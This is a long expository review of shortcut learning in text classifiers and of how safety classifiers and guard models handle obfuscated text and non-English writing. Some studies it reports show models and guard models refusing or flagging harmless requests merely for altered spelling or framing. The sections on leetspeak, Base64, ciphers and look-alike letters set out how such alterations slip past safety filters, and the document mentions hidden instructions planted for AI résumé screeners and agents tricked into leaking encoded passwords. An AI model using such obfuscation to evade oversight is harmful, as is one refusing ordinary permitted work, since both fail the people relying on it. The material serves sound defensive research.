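*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a more specific mechanism, which works through the size of a classifier's errors:

1. In standard training, each example changes the weights in proportion to its error, 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. At the start p is about 0.5, so every example has a large effect.
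2. The stronger feature gains influence faster, and p rises on all the examples that it gets right.
3. As p approaches 1, those examples lose their effect. At p = 0.99, an example changes the weights by a fiftieth as much as it did at the start.
4. The weaker feature could have been learned from the same examples, but they now provide almost no signal.

Suppose the signal for language in a model's activations is three times as large as the signal for code, and the two always agree in training. A simple linear classifier changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. Each feature adds its weight times its size to the score, so language's contribution grows nine times as fast as code's. When the score reaches 4.6 nats (p = 0.99), language contributes about 4.1 and code about 0.5. On Spanish prose, where the two disagree, the score favors the label that language predicts by 3.7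 nats, a probability of 97.5%. If language had not predicted the label in training, code would have supplied all 4.6 nats.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network with two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly across examples. In a small demonstration, the researchers shifted the training points just enough for a straight line to separate the two classes, and the network no longer used the vertical axis. Longer training and several standard techniques against overfitting did not help, but penalizing large output scores did, because it kept the first feature from making the network so confident.

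Starvation does no harm if the dominant feature remains reliable, and it can prevent a network from overfitting to weaker features. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), language models can often predict a text from particular words, a sentence template, its style or its topic, and a low training error implies that the model has learned the easiest of these features.

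The same mechanism can sometimes help a network escape a shortcut, provided the data contains some examples where the shortcut fails. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. When this gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples, the networks soon learned it, and those examples lost their influence on training. The other 10% then produced gradients 9 to 17 times as large. Among two-layer networks with two attention heads, 77% of runs eventually found the true rule, compared with none when the shortcut was right only half the time. But among the simplest one-layer networks, no runs found the rule with the unbalanced data, compared with 33% when the shortcut was right half the time. The task is artificial, and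 Chou and Hoang had not yet confirmed the mechanism by intervening on it directly, so the result does not justify collecting unbalanced data on purpose.

### The feature-strength study

These mechanisms suggest that a feature might tend to win or lose regardless of which feature it competes with. A study posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, which supplied the example of Spanish code and English prose, tested this for text on a large scale. Earlier experiments had set up similar contests, such as the 20 ambiguous tasks in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), which paired four linguistic features with five surface features. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues had found that a feature's influence can be predicted from how easily it can be extracted after pre-training and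 how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data provides.

The LessWrong study covered 37 features, each with two values. Some were surface features, such as language (Spanish or English), capital letters, or leetspeak, in which digits replace letters ("l3375p34k"). Others concerned style or structure, such as formality, hedging, or whether the text tells a story. A third group concerned content and behaviour, such as lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim). The researchers also used artificial triggers, such as a random string inserted once.

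The 37 features make 666 pairs, and the researchers could build all four kinds of text for 663 of them. They trained on two kinds and tested on the other two, then repeated this with the correlation reversed, so that Spanish went with prose and English with code. That gave 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features. Most experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The researchers fine-tuned it as a classifier and separately trained probes on its activations.

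The result of each contest is the average log-odds in favour of feature A on the two kinds of text left out of training. The researchers found that they could approximate it with one number per feature:

D(A, B) ≈ S(A) − S(B)

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If language had a strength of 6 and code a strength of 2.6, a classifier should follow language over code by 3.4 nats. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every strength would not change the predictions.

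To test these ratings, the researchers recalculated them without one pair of features, then used them to predict that pair's winner. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Differences in text length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner little or no better than chance.

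Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, and both affect a passage from beginning to end. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, which is a problem for safety classifiers because they need to detect features like these. If every lie in a training set is in Spanish and every true statement is in English, a classifier trained on it to detect lies will probably learn to detect Spanish instead.

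#### Differences between probes and fine-tuned classifiers

The rankings for probes and fine-tuning agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean identical rankings). For probes, a feature's strength closely matched how far it moved the model's average activations. Fine-tuned classifiers responded much more strongly to the inserted triggers than expected from that shift. The researchers couldn't establish why, but suspected that fine-tuning uses the model's ability to attend to single tokens.

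Another reason could be that fine-tuning changes how the model represents a cue. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that every review with the word "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the words that the model represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". A separate sentiment classifier rated the old and new sets of similar words an average of 67 percentage points apart. After fine-tuning on unbiased reviews, the difference was about 0.1 points. A probe can't have this effect, because it leaves the model unchanged.

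The probe rankings also depended on the layer. Language was strong in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle ones, and rose to the top near the end. The drop fits other evidence that middle layers represent content more independently of language. Whether a text argues for a position was strongest in the middle layers. A developer worried about a probe learning language might therefore do better with a middle layer. That would help less with lying and sycophancy, which stayed near the bottom in every layer.

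#### Larger models and other checks

Probe rankings from the small model correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those from four other models, including Qwen3-32B and models from two other families. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92.

With Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most and became more competitive, but the others remained weak. The probes improved less. Other research gives little reason to expect that scale alone will solve the problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on the same data. All three learned accidental correlations from it, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, and the smallest model learned them most consistently. Zhou and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably more robust to shortcuts.

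A single strength per feature doesn't fully explain which feature a classifier learns. Under fine-tuning, the result sometimes depended on the direction of the correlation between the two features. The classifier learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were roughly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every text the same label. The ranking of features by strength also held less well when six features predicted the label at once.

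An automated AI system and a coding assistant did most of the work on the study, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers rated its rigour slightly below that of a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worried most about the generated passages, which they had only spot-checked. The broad ranking is more trustworthy than any single figure because it recurred across several models and measurement methods.

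### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For probes, a short calculation explains most of these results. Suppose that a passage's average activation is a baseline m plus or minus one vector for each feature. Spanish adds d_A and English subtracts it, while code adds d_B and prose subtracts it. The two kinds of training text then lie, on average, at these points:

- Spanish code (label X): m + d_A + d_B
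- English prose (label Y): m − d_A − d_B

A simple probe points from the average of one class to the average of the other, so its weight vector w is proportional to d_A + d_B. It sets its threshold halfway between them, at m. Spanish prose, which the probe has never seen, lies at m + d_A − d_B. Its score is

(d_A + d_B) · (d_A − d_B) = |d_A|² − |d_B|²

The cross terms d_A · d_B cancel, so the result holds even if the two vectors point in similar directions. If |d_A| is larger than |d_B|, the probe labels these texts by language. Spanish prose gets a positive score and the label X, and English code gets the negative of that score and the label Y.

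Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Let d_A = (4, 1) and d_B = (1, 2). Then w = (5, 3), and Spanish prose lies at (3, −1) from the baseline. Its score is 5 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 12, which equals |d_A|² − |d_B|² = 17 − 5. This is lower than the score of 34 for Spanish code, but the probe still mislabels Spanish prose. For the probe to classify by code instead of Spanish, the code vector d_B would have to be more than 1.84 times as long as it is now.

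The formula also explains why one number per feature works so well. A feature's strength is proportional to its squared length, and the outcome when two features compete is the difference between their strengths.

The calculation is exact only for a probe that compares class averages. It is a good approximation for the study's strongly regularised probes, whose training heavily penalises large weights. Other probes also account for how much activations vary along each direction within a class, which changes the relevant lengths. The calculation is also less accurate for real activations because features don't combine perfectly in them.

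Hermann and colleagues found that linear models have almost no bias toward available features. The probe in the LessWrong study is also linear, but its results differed, mainly because of the training data. Hermann and colleagues' data included many examples where the two features disagreed, and a linear model can learn from these to give a faint but reliable feature a larger weight. In the LessWrong study, the features never disagreed in training, so the probe had no such examples to learn from. Strong regularisation would also have discouraged the large weight that a faint feature needs.

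### Helping the weaker feature to win

The researchers tried four ways of making a classifier learn the weaker feature. One was to make that feature more obvious, such as by turning every sentence of a deceptive passage into a blatant lie. This moved fine-tuned classifiers toward the weaker feature by about 3.7 nats on average, which changed the feature they learned in 58% of near-ties but not where one feature had clearly won. One classifier had learned emotional tone instead of lying. When given an unemotional passage of absurd claims about the tides, it still chose the label paired with flat, truthful text, by 5.6 nats. Probes moved by only 0.22 nats on average, and the feature they learned changed in one of 663 contests.

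Naming the intended feature in the prompt worked better for fine-tuning. The researchers told the model which property to judge, told it to ignore everything else, and then trained it on the same ambiguous examples. In most comparisons, this moved the classifier toward the named feature, even when it had previously favored the other one. The classifier sometimes relied less on the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when they were named, perhaps because there was little room for an increase. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well even for lying. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that instructions could also shift which feature models used when they learned from examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, especially if the models had been trained to follow instructions.

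Naming barely affected the probes, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the model's activations. The activations for the passage hardly changed, so d_A and d_B stayed almost the same, and so did the winning feature. A developer who wants a written policy to keep a classifier on the right feature will therefore get better results from fine-tuning than from this type of probe.

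The researchers also added counterexamples, such as Spanish prose labelled Y and English code labelled X. For both kinds of classifier, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the data. A team with a very large dataset can therefore add a fixed number of counterexamples instead of increasing the number in proportion to the dataset.

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues gives roughly the same answer. With the 5,000-bit rule described earlier, a learner should abandon the shortcut at about 10,700 examples if 10% are counterexamples, and at about 61,900 if 1% are. The total rises almost sixfold, but the number of counterexamples falls from about 1,070 to 620. A probe that compared only class averages would respond to the share of counterexamples, so the probe calculation probably does not hold here. Misclassified examples have more influence on a real probe,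 as they do in gradient starvation.

In the last experiment, the researchers added a third kind of text to the training data. In the running example, the classifier would train on Spanish code (X), English prose (Y) and Spanish prose (Y), and then be tested on English code. Language alone can no longer predict the labels, because Spanish texts have both labels. Across the 663 pairs, nearly every classifier moved toward the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and 69% classified the fourth kind of text correctly.

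The method failed when the rival feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. When the rival was leetspeak, the third kind of text made hardly any difference. One possible reason is that three kinds of text are consistent with two rules. A classifier could learn that all lies get label X, or that only lies in leetspeak do. Ruling out the second rule requires the fourth kind of text, lies in ordinary spelling, which a classifier following that rule would miss. Leetspeak also breaks words into unusual tokens, which may make a lie harder for the model to recognise.

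### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

The classifiers described so far are discriminative, which means they learn the probability of a label given a text, P(y | x). A generative classifier learns P(x | y), the probability of a text given each label. For example, a language model can learn to write toxic comments after one label token and harmless comments after another. To classify a new comment, the system calculates the probability of the whole comment after each label, adjusts for how common each label is if necessary, and chooses the label with the higher result.

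Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classification protects against gradient starvation. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a shortcut gives it the right labels, but a generative one has to predict every word of the text, so it must keep learning about the other features too. They measured the gradients during training on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, in which mentions of some demographic groups correlate with the label. On comments that fit the correlation, the discriminative model's gradients soon shrank almost to nothing, while the generative model's did not.

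Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group of test examples that share a label and a surface feature, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. The generative classifier reached 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for a standard discriminative one. However, its accuracy on the full test set was much lower than the discriminative classifier's, at 79.8% against 90.6%.

The Amazon study *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It first compared two small networks of nearly the same size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data where a spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network did better overall and on the worst group, whatever the amount of data. As the researchers added irrelevant features, the generative network's performance fell almost to chance, apparently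 because it had to model the noise as well.

They then had a language model rewrite film reviews so that most positive ones were in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. With a 90/10 correlation, both BERT (discriminative) and GPT-2 (generative) were about 90% accurate overall. On the worst group, BERT's accuracy was about 27% and GPT-2's was close to zero. The two models also differ in design and pre-training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one with matched networks.

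Both teams also tested a hybrid on CivilComments. It learns to predict the whole text and then the label, so it trains like a language model but classifies in a single step. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for models with identical designs, and Kasa and colleagues' results for their largest models trained from scratch.

| Study | Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
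| Li and colleagues | Discriminative | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| | Hybrid (label last) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| | Generative (label first) | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues | Discriminative (BERT) | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| | Hybrid (GPT-2, label last) | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| | Generative (GPT-2, label first) | 90.0% | 36.7% |

The generative classifier has the best worst-group accuracy in one study and the lowest in the other, and the hybrid helps only in the second. The studies may disagree partly because the classifiers differ in how readily they label a comment toxic. Most comments are harmless, so a classifier that flags more of them can do better on the toxic groups while losing overall accuracy, even if it relies on the demographic cue just as much. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their generative classifier gained 26 points on the worst group and lost almost 12 overall.

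The same problem affects one of the most striking results from Amazon, in which the smallest generative GPT-2 had 88.6% accuracy overall but a worst-group accuracy of zero. A classifier that called every comment harmless would get the same scores if 88.6% of the comments were harmless. The model had probably learned nothing useful, which is a different failure from relying on a shortcut.

In Li and colleagues' artificial data, the generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after only 16 examples. It did worse than the discriminative method when they made the core feature noisier, and they don't claim that generative classifiers are always better. Kasa and colleagues add that this generative method had an unfair advantage, because its assumptions exactly matched how the data had been generated.

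There is a further reason for doubt if the shortcut is language, though neither team tested this case. A generative classifier trained on Spanish code (label X) and English prose (label Y) has seen only English after label Y, so it would assign a low probability to almost every Spanish word after that label. If the log-probability of each token in a 200-token passage of Spanish prose were 0.1 nats higher after label X, the total would favour the wrong label by 20 nats.

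## Altered spelling and encoded text

Leetspeak was among the strongest features in the LessWrong study, so a classifier will probably learn it ahead of the content whenever the training data links it to a label. Other alterations include typos, letters from another alphabet, invisible characters, and encodings such as Base64. They cause different problems because they preserve different information for a person, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a decoder (a program that restores the original).

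### Kinds of alteration

The table applies seven alterations to the phrase "bake bread".

| Alteration | Result | Human reader | Tokenizer | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "bake braed" | Reads it easily | Splits the misspelt word | Has to guess, like a spellchecker |
| Leetspeak | "84k3 8r34d" | Reads it with practice | Splits most words | Restores most of it, but some digits are ambiguous |
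| Look-alike letters | Looks unchanged, but some letters are Cyrillic | Notices nothing | Receives different characters | Restores Latin text exactly |
| Invisible characters | Looks unchanged | Notices nothing | Receives extra characters inside words | Deletes them |
| Spacing | "b a k e b r e a d" | Reads it | Receives single letters | Has to guess where words end |
| Caesar cipher (letters moved three places) | "edhn euhdg" | Has to work it out | Receives unfamiliar strings | Restores it exactly |
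| Base64 | "YmFrZSBicmVhZA==" | Can't read it | Receives unfamiliar strings | Restores it exactly |

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, separates alterations that people can still read from encodings such as Base64. It mentions look-alike letters in both groups. They fit both because the text looks like ordinary English to a person but reaches the machine as a mixture of two alphabets.

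A person and a decoder can also recover different text. In one common version of leetspeak, both "i" and "l" become 1, so "bill" becomes "8111", which could equally be a house number. A person would use the rest of the sentence to decide, but a program that swaps digits back into letters would convert real numbers too. Base64 has no such ambiguity, but it hides words more thoroughly. It converts three characters at a time, so the encoded form of a word depends on its position in the text. For example, "bread" on its own becomes "YnJlYWQ=", but that string doesn't appear in the encoded form of "bake bread". A classifier therefore can't learn one Base64 spelling for each word.

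### How altered text breaks into tokens

Many language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring strings that occurs most often in a large body of text. A string such as "euhdg" hardly ever occurs, so the tokenizer assembles it from shorter pieces.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, show the effect on an extract from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. A Caesar cipher turns the opening words into "L kdyh d guhdp". Both versions have 613 characters, but GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original into 128 tokens and the ciphered version into 294:

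- original: 613 / 128 = 4.8 characters per token
- ciphered: 613 / 294 = 2.1 characters per token

Look-alike letters can have a larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones, the number of characters stayed the same but the number of tokens roughly quadrupled.

These shorter tokens also carry less information about the topic. The token for "bread" appears in thousands of training texts about food, whereas a two-letter fragment appears in many unrelated words. The model's later layers must combine the fragments to represent the meaning, and whether they succeed depends on the model and on how often that kind of alteration appeared in its training data.

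### Lost meaning and learned suspicion

A classifier can fail on altered text in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may no longer recover what the text says, which is lost meaning. Or it may treat the alteration itself as a sign of harm, which is learned suspicion, whether or not it could have read the text. The two failures usually produce different errors:

| | Harmful altered text | Harmless altered text |
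|---|---|---|
| Classifier recovers the meaning | Correctly flagged | Correctly allowed |
| Lost meaning | Missed | Allowed, but only by default |
| Learned suspicion | Flagged for the wrong reason | Wrongly flagged |

The row for lost meaning assumes that the classifier allows text when it recognises nothing in it. If the classifier flags such text, its errors look the same as those caused by learned suspicion.

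A test with only harmful text can't reveal learned suspicion, as the results for Llama and Qwen showed earlier, and a test with only harmless text can't reveal lost meaning. Zhang and colleagues combine the two refusal rates in the "harm gap":

harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the refusal rates on the two sets fell from 0.82 in plain text to zero with look-alike letters, because the model refused 99% of both sets. The gap would also have been zero if the model had refused 1% of both, but then the more likely cause would have been that it couldn't understand the altered text. Researchers therefore need both refusal rates as well as the gap, and a plain-text baseline.

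A high refusal rate on both sets doesn't prove that a model has learned to be suspicious of altered text, since it may refuse what it can't read. To check for this, the team asked the models to decode and restate the requests. All four chat models did so for 88% to 98% of the text with look-alike letters, so an inability to read doesn't explain Llama's refusals. With bold mathematical letters, however, Mistral-7B refused every request in both sets and couldn't decode any of them.

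The automated judge in this study counted a reply as a refusal even if it merely repeated the encoded text or had nothing to do with the request. Two annotators who checked a sample put 63% and 49% of the "refusals" in this category. For look-alike letters, leaving out the replies that repeated the text barely changed the harm gaps. Irrelevant replies still counted as refusals, though, so the refusal rates may overstate how often the models declined to help.

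#### Evidence of lost meaning

In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) counted misunderstandings separately from refusals. Maddula sent 300 harmful requests in seven versions to five small open models. A language model then judged whether each reply had helped with the request, handled it safely or misunderstood it. The table gives the results for five of the versions; the remainder is the few replies that the judge couldn't classify.

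| Version | Helped | Handled safely | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Leetspeak | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

The share of requests that the models handled safely fell by more than half in Base64, although a benchmark that counted only harmful help would rank them as safest there. Of the 343 requests that the models had helped with in plain text, they misunderstood 299 in Base64 and responded safely to only 34. Mistral answered one harmful request with a recipe for tomato sauce. In another, it took "573p-by-573p", leetspeak for "step-by-step", as the dimensions of an image.

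The models differed widely. Gemma 2 9B handled 83% of the Base64 requests safely, while Mistral misunderstood almost 97% of them. The altered versions also contained emojis or extra wording, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the altered characters. A human annotator found fewer misunderstandings than the automated judge, which suggests that the highest rates are somewhat too high. The study included no harmless requests, so it couldn't measure whether the models had learned to treat altered text itself as suspicious.

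#### Evidence of learned suspicion

Mistral's results in the study by Zhang and colleagues show how a learned tendency to refuse altered text can look like better safety. The model refused 38% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones in plain text, but 91% and 63% when the requests used look-alike letters. A test with only harmful requests would have shown a large improvement, even though the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 37 to 28 percentage points. That decrease was within the margin of error, but the decreases for the other three models were not.

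The models sometimes reacted more to the sentence announcing that the text was encoded than to the altered characters. That sentence had caused refusals even around readable text, and on Llama it accounted for 0.67 of the 0.84 drop in the harm gap. On Qwen2.5-7B, the altered letters caused almost all of the drop. A developer who saw only the combined result could easily try to fix the wrong cue.

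General safety training helped but did not remove the problem. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published versions from successive stages of its training. This training included harmless examples meant to reduce needless refusals. Between the first and last stages, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 with look-alike letters, so the difference between plain and altered text stayed at about 0.35. The refusal rate on harmful altered requests went from 99% to 94%, so a benchmark containing only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement.

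### Three guard models on altered chemical requests

The studies by Maddula and by Zhang and colleagues tested chat models. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three dedicated guard models: Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron Content Safety. It used the same requests for 13 chemicals with known risks and 13 control chemicals with similar properties. Each request appeared in 16 versions, which changed its language, characters or framing, so each guard model judged 208 risk requests and 208 control requests.

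| Guard model | Risk requests restricted | Control requests restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 26.0% | 34.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 1.0% | 1.0% |

None of the three distinguished the groups well. Llama Guard restricted 71 control requests and 54 risk requests, but with so few chemicals the difference could be chance. Its results on individual versions look more like learned suspicion. After a change to the Unicode characters, it allowed only one of the 13 control requests, compared with about two thirds of control requests overall. The true share allowed for that version could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 33%, which is still well below the overall rate. In one format, Llama Guard also restricted every translated request in both groups.

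The translations might have changed the meaning, so the team checked samples by translating them back. Welsh, Swahili, Khmer and Uzbek passed, while Amharic failed because only one of three requests for practical help kept its meaning. The check used only six requests per language. If translation distorted a fifth of all requests, all six would still come through intact about 26% of the time.

The low restriction rates of the other two guard models could reflect a lack of chemistry knowledge rather than a failure to process altered text. Separating the groups requires identifying which chemicals are dangerous, and a model that can't do this would produce the same result in plain English. The three models' instructions also differed, since gpt-oss-safeguard had a written chemistry policy, Nemotron had a short task description, and Llama Guard received only the request. The comparison is therefore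 stronger evidence that a high restriction rate doesn't imply good judgement than evidence of how the three products rank.

In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard requests about 12 risk chemicals and six similar control chemicals under 90 conditions. With three versions of an academic framing, the model restricted all 72 risk requests and all 36 control requests. It had allowed over 90% of both groups in the three-model test, so how a request was presented affected its verdict far more than the chemical did.

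### Detecting alteration by counting characters per token

Some filters look only for signs of alteration and don't try to recover the meaning. Zychlinski and Kainan built one that marks a text as obfuscated if its average number of characters per token falls below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. The speech extract is well above this threshold in plain English and well below it in cipher. The method adds almost no computation, because a language model has to tokenize its input anyway.

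They tested the filter on about 20,000 ordinary English prompts and five altered versions of each: Base64, binary code, leetspeak, a Caesar cipher and reversed text. Across four tokenizers, it classified 99.7% to 99.9% of the texts correctly. For any given tokenizer, accuracy was the same on four of the five alterations, which suggests that most of the errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. If so, the false-positive rate was about 0.8% with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

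That rate would still matter at scale. The earlier invented example of a million requests had 5,195 encoded requests, of which 200 were harmful. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.8% would also mark about 8,000 plain requests. The filter recognises altered text with high accuracy, but most of the texts it marked in this example would be harmless.

The filter became much worse at separating altered text from ordinary text when the researchers included Chinese and Arabic, because ordinary text in those languages also has few characters per token. To fix this, they used a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which often needs several tokens for a single Chinese character. For example, it splits the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") into six tokens. Decoded one at a time, those tokens each produce at least one character, so their combined length is at least twice that of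 the original. In English text the two lengths are equal. Comparing the lengths therefore identifies text in another script, so the filter doesn't misclassify it as obfuscated English. The researchers didn't test altered Chinese or Arabic.

They also didn't test unusual but harmless text in the Latin alphabet. The filter would probably flag some of it, including computer logs and perhaps text in languages that are rare in the tokenizer's training data. The risk is higher with a version of the filter for partly encoded messages. It examines a few tokens at a time, so a single product code in an otherwise ordinary message might trigger it.

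### A shared internal signal for encoding

A probe can also detect encoding from a model's activations. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied models while they wrote text in nine kinds of code, including ciphers and messages hidden in the first letters of lines. The researchers wanted to catch AI agents that an attacker has tricked into leaking encoded passwords. For each kind of code, they subtracted the average activation during ordinary writing from the average during encoding. The nine directions were similar to one another. A probe trained on eight kinds of code could recognise the ninth, with an average AUC of at least 0.975 in every model.

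If most of the encoded examples in a safety dataset are harmful, a probe trained on it could reach high accuracy by using such a direction as a shortcut, just as a probe can follow language instead of code. The study measured models as they wrote, so it doesn't show that this happens in classifiers that read incoming text. Reading a Base64 request may produce a different signal.

The probe responded to encoding whether or not it was harmful. It never fired on 300 maths problems, which rules out difficult reasoning as the explanation in that case. It did fire on harmless explanations of how encodings work, but that test had only five examples. In a larger test with 46 harmless encoding tasks, the false-positive rate was zero on Qwen-7B, 18.8% on Mistral-7B and 100% on Phi-3.5. Revankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the models themselves. In their analysis, Phi-3.5's activations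 for explaining an encoding and for secretly encoding a password overlapped completely, so a linear probe could not separate them. A probe that works well on one model may be useless on another, even with the same training method.

### Ordinary uses of altered text

Programmers paste encoded data, error logs and configuration files into chatbots. Text copied from websites can contain invisible characters or Cyrillic look-alikes that the user never notices. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard model for AI agents, includes harmless counterparts to encoding attacks in its risk categories. One is a request to decode the Base64 version of "Hello World", and another is a question about why web addresses use "%20" for a space. Others involve practising pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese, and tracking an order with a code such as "A7B3D".

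Everyday writing can look altered too. People who type Arabic in Latin letters often use digits such as 3 and 7 for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, and the result resembles leetspeak. Dialect spellings such as "dinnae" can look like errors to a system trained on standard English. Scanning software confuses similar shapes, so it may turn "modern" into "modem" or the letter "l" into the number 1. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep neighbouring letters from joining, and many emojis use another to combine several symbols into one.

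Evidence of wrongful flagging comes mostly from artificial alterations of harmless requests, such as the look-alike letters in Zhang and colleagues' study. They also describe an experiment by Handa and colleagues (2025), who rewrote 50 harmful requests to be harmless while keeping the alarming vocabulary, then put them through five ciphers. In the worst case, 40% of the harmless requests were flagged as unsafe. Of the 11 papers on altered or disguised attacks that Zhang and colleagues checked, only this one reported such a rate for altered harmless text. Because there are so few tests of this kind, we have little basis for estimating how often guard models flag harmless text in romanised Arabic, dialect spelling or scanned documents.

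Some systems are designed to treat hidden or mixed characters as a warning sign. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents a filter that checks job applications for hidden instructions to an AI screener. It reports invisible characters and words that mix alphabets, regardless of the text's meaning. This makes sense for attacks that depend on concealment, and the filter caught every concealed instruction in the test. It flagged none of the 32 clean résumés, but these were synthetic, and a sample of that size is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 9%. Barach warns that mistakes would probably affect some applicants more than others, because unusual formatting depends partly on the tools and templates available to them, and recommends that a person review each flagged application before anyone rejects it.

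## Language, dialect and non-native writing

A classifier that makes more mistakes on Turkish or African American English repeatedly harms the same people, because they can't easily change their language or dialect.

A translated request can get a different verdict because the classifier reads the second language badly, because it treats the language itself as a cue, or because the translation no longer says the same thing. These explanations predict different errors:

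| Explanation | Expected pattern of errors | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak comprehension | Mistakes on harmful and harmless texts, mostly in languages that are rare in training data | Ask the model to restate the text |
| Language used as a cue | Verdicts on harmful and harmless texts move in the same direction, even in languages the model reads well | Translate both kinds of text and compare the changes |
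| Changed meaning | Changes in a few particular texts, often shared by several classifiers | Ask a native speaker to compare the versions |

If translation changes a request's meaning, a classifier's new verdict may be correct. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a translation in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, that had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A guard model would be right to block the English request and allow the translation.

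### Language as a direction in a model's activations

The earlier calculation for probes treated language as a vector that Spanish text adds to an activation and English text subtracts. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for such directions in three chat models and compared them with safety-related directions. They used sparse autoencoders, in which each feature has its own direction and, when active, adds a multiple of that direction to the activation.

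The researchers gave the models questions about hazardous or unethical uses of technology in eight languages, and language-model judges labelled each answer harmful or harmless. They recorded the activation at the prompt's last token at every layer. They then ranked the features by how much each one revealed about the answer's label, and kept the five most associated with harmful answers in each language. They used a similar ranking, based on whether the prompt was in a given language, such as Hindi, to choose five features for each language.

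They measured the overlap between a harm feature a and a language feature b by the cosine of the angle between their directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For each harm feature, the study took the highest cosine with any of the five language features, then averaged these values. In the last third of the layers, the average was 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only about 0.1 in Gemma-2-9B. Random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap in Llama and Qwen is substantial. The highest value was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen.

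Such an overlap could shift a probe's score. Suppose the probe's weight vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for Hindi, and that writing in Hindi moves the activation 4 units in that direction. The log-odds then rise by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 nats whatever the text says, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.77. Training can find weights that avoid this, but only if the shift increases the loss on the training data.

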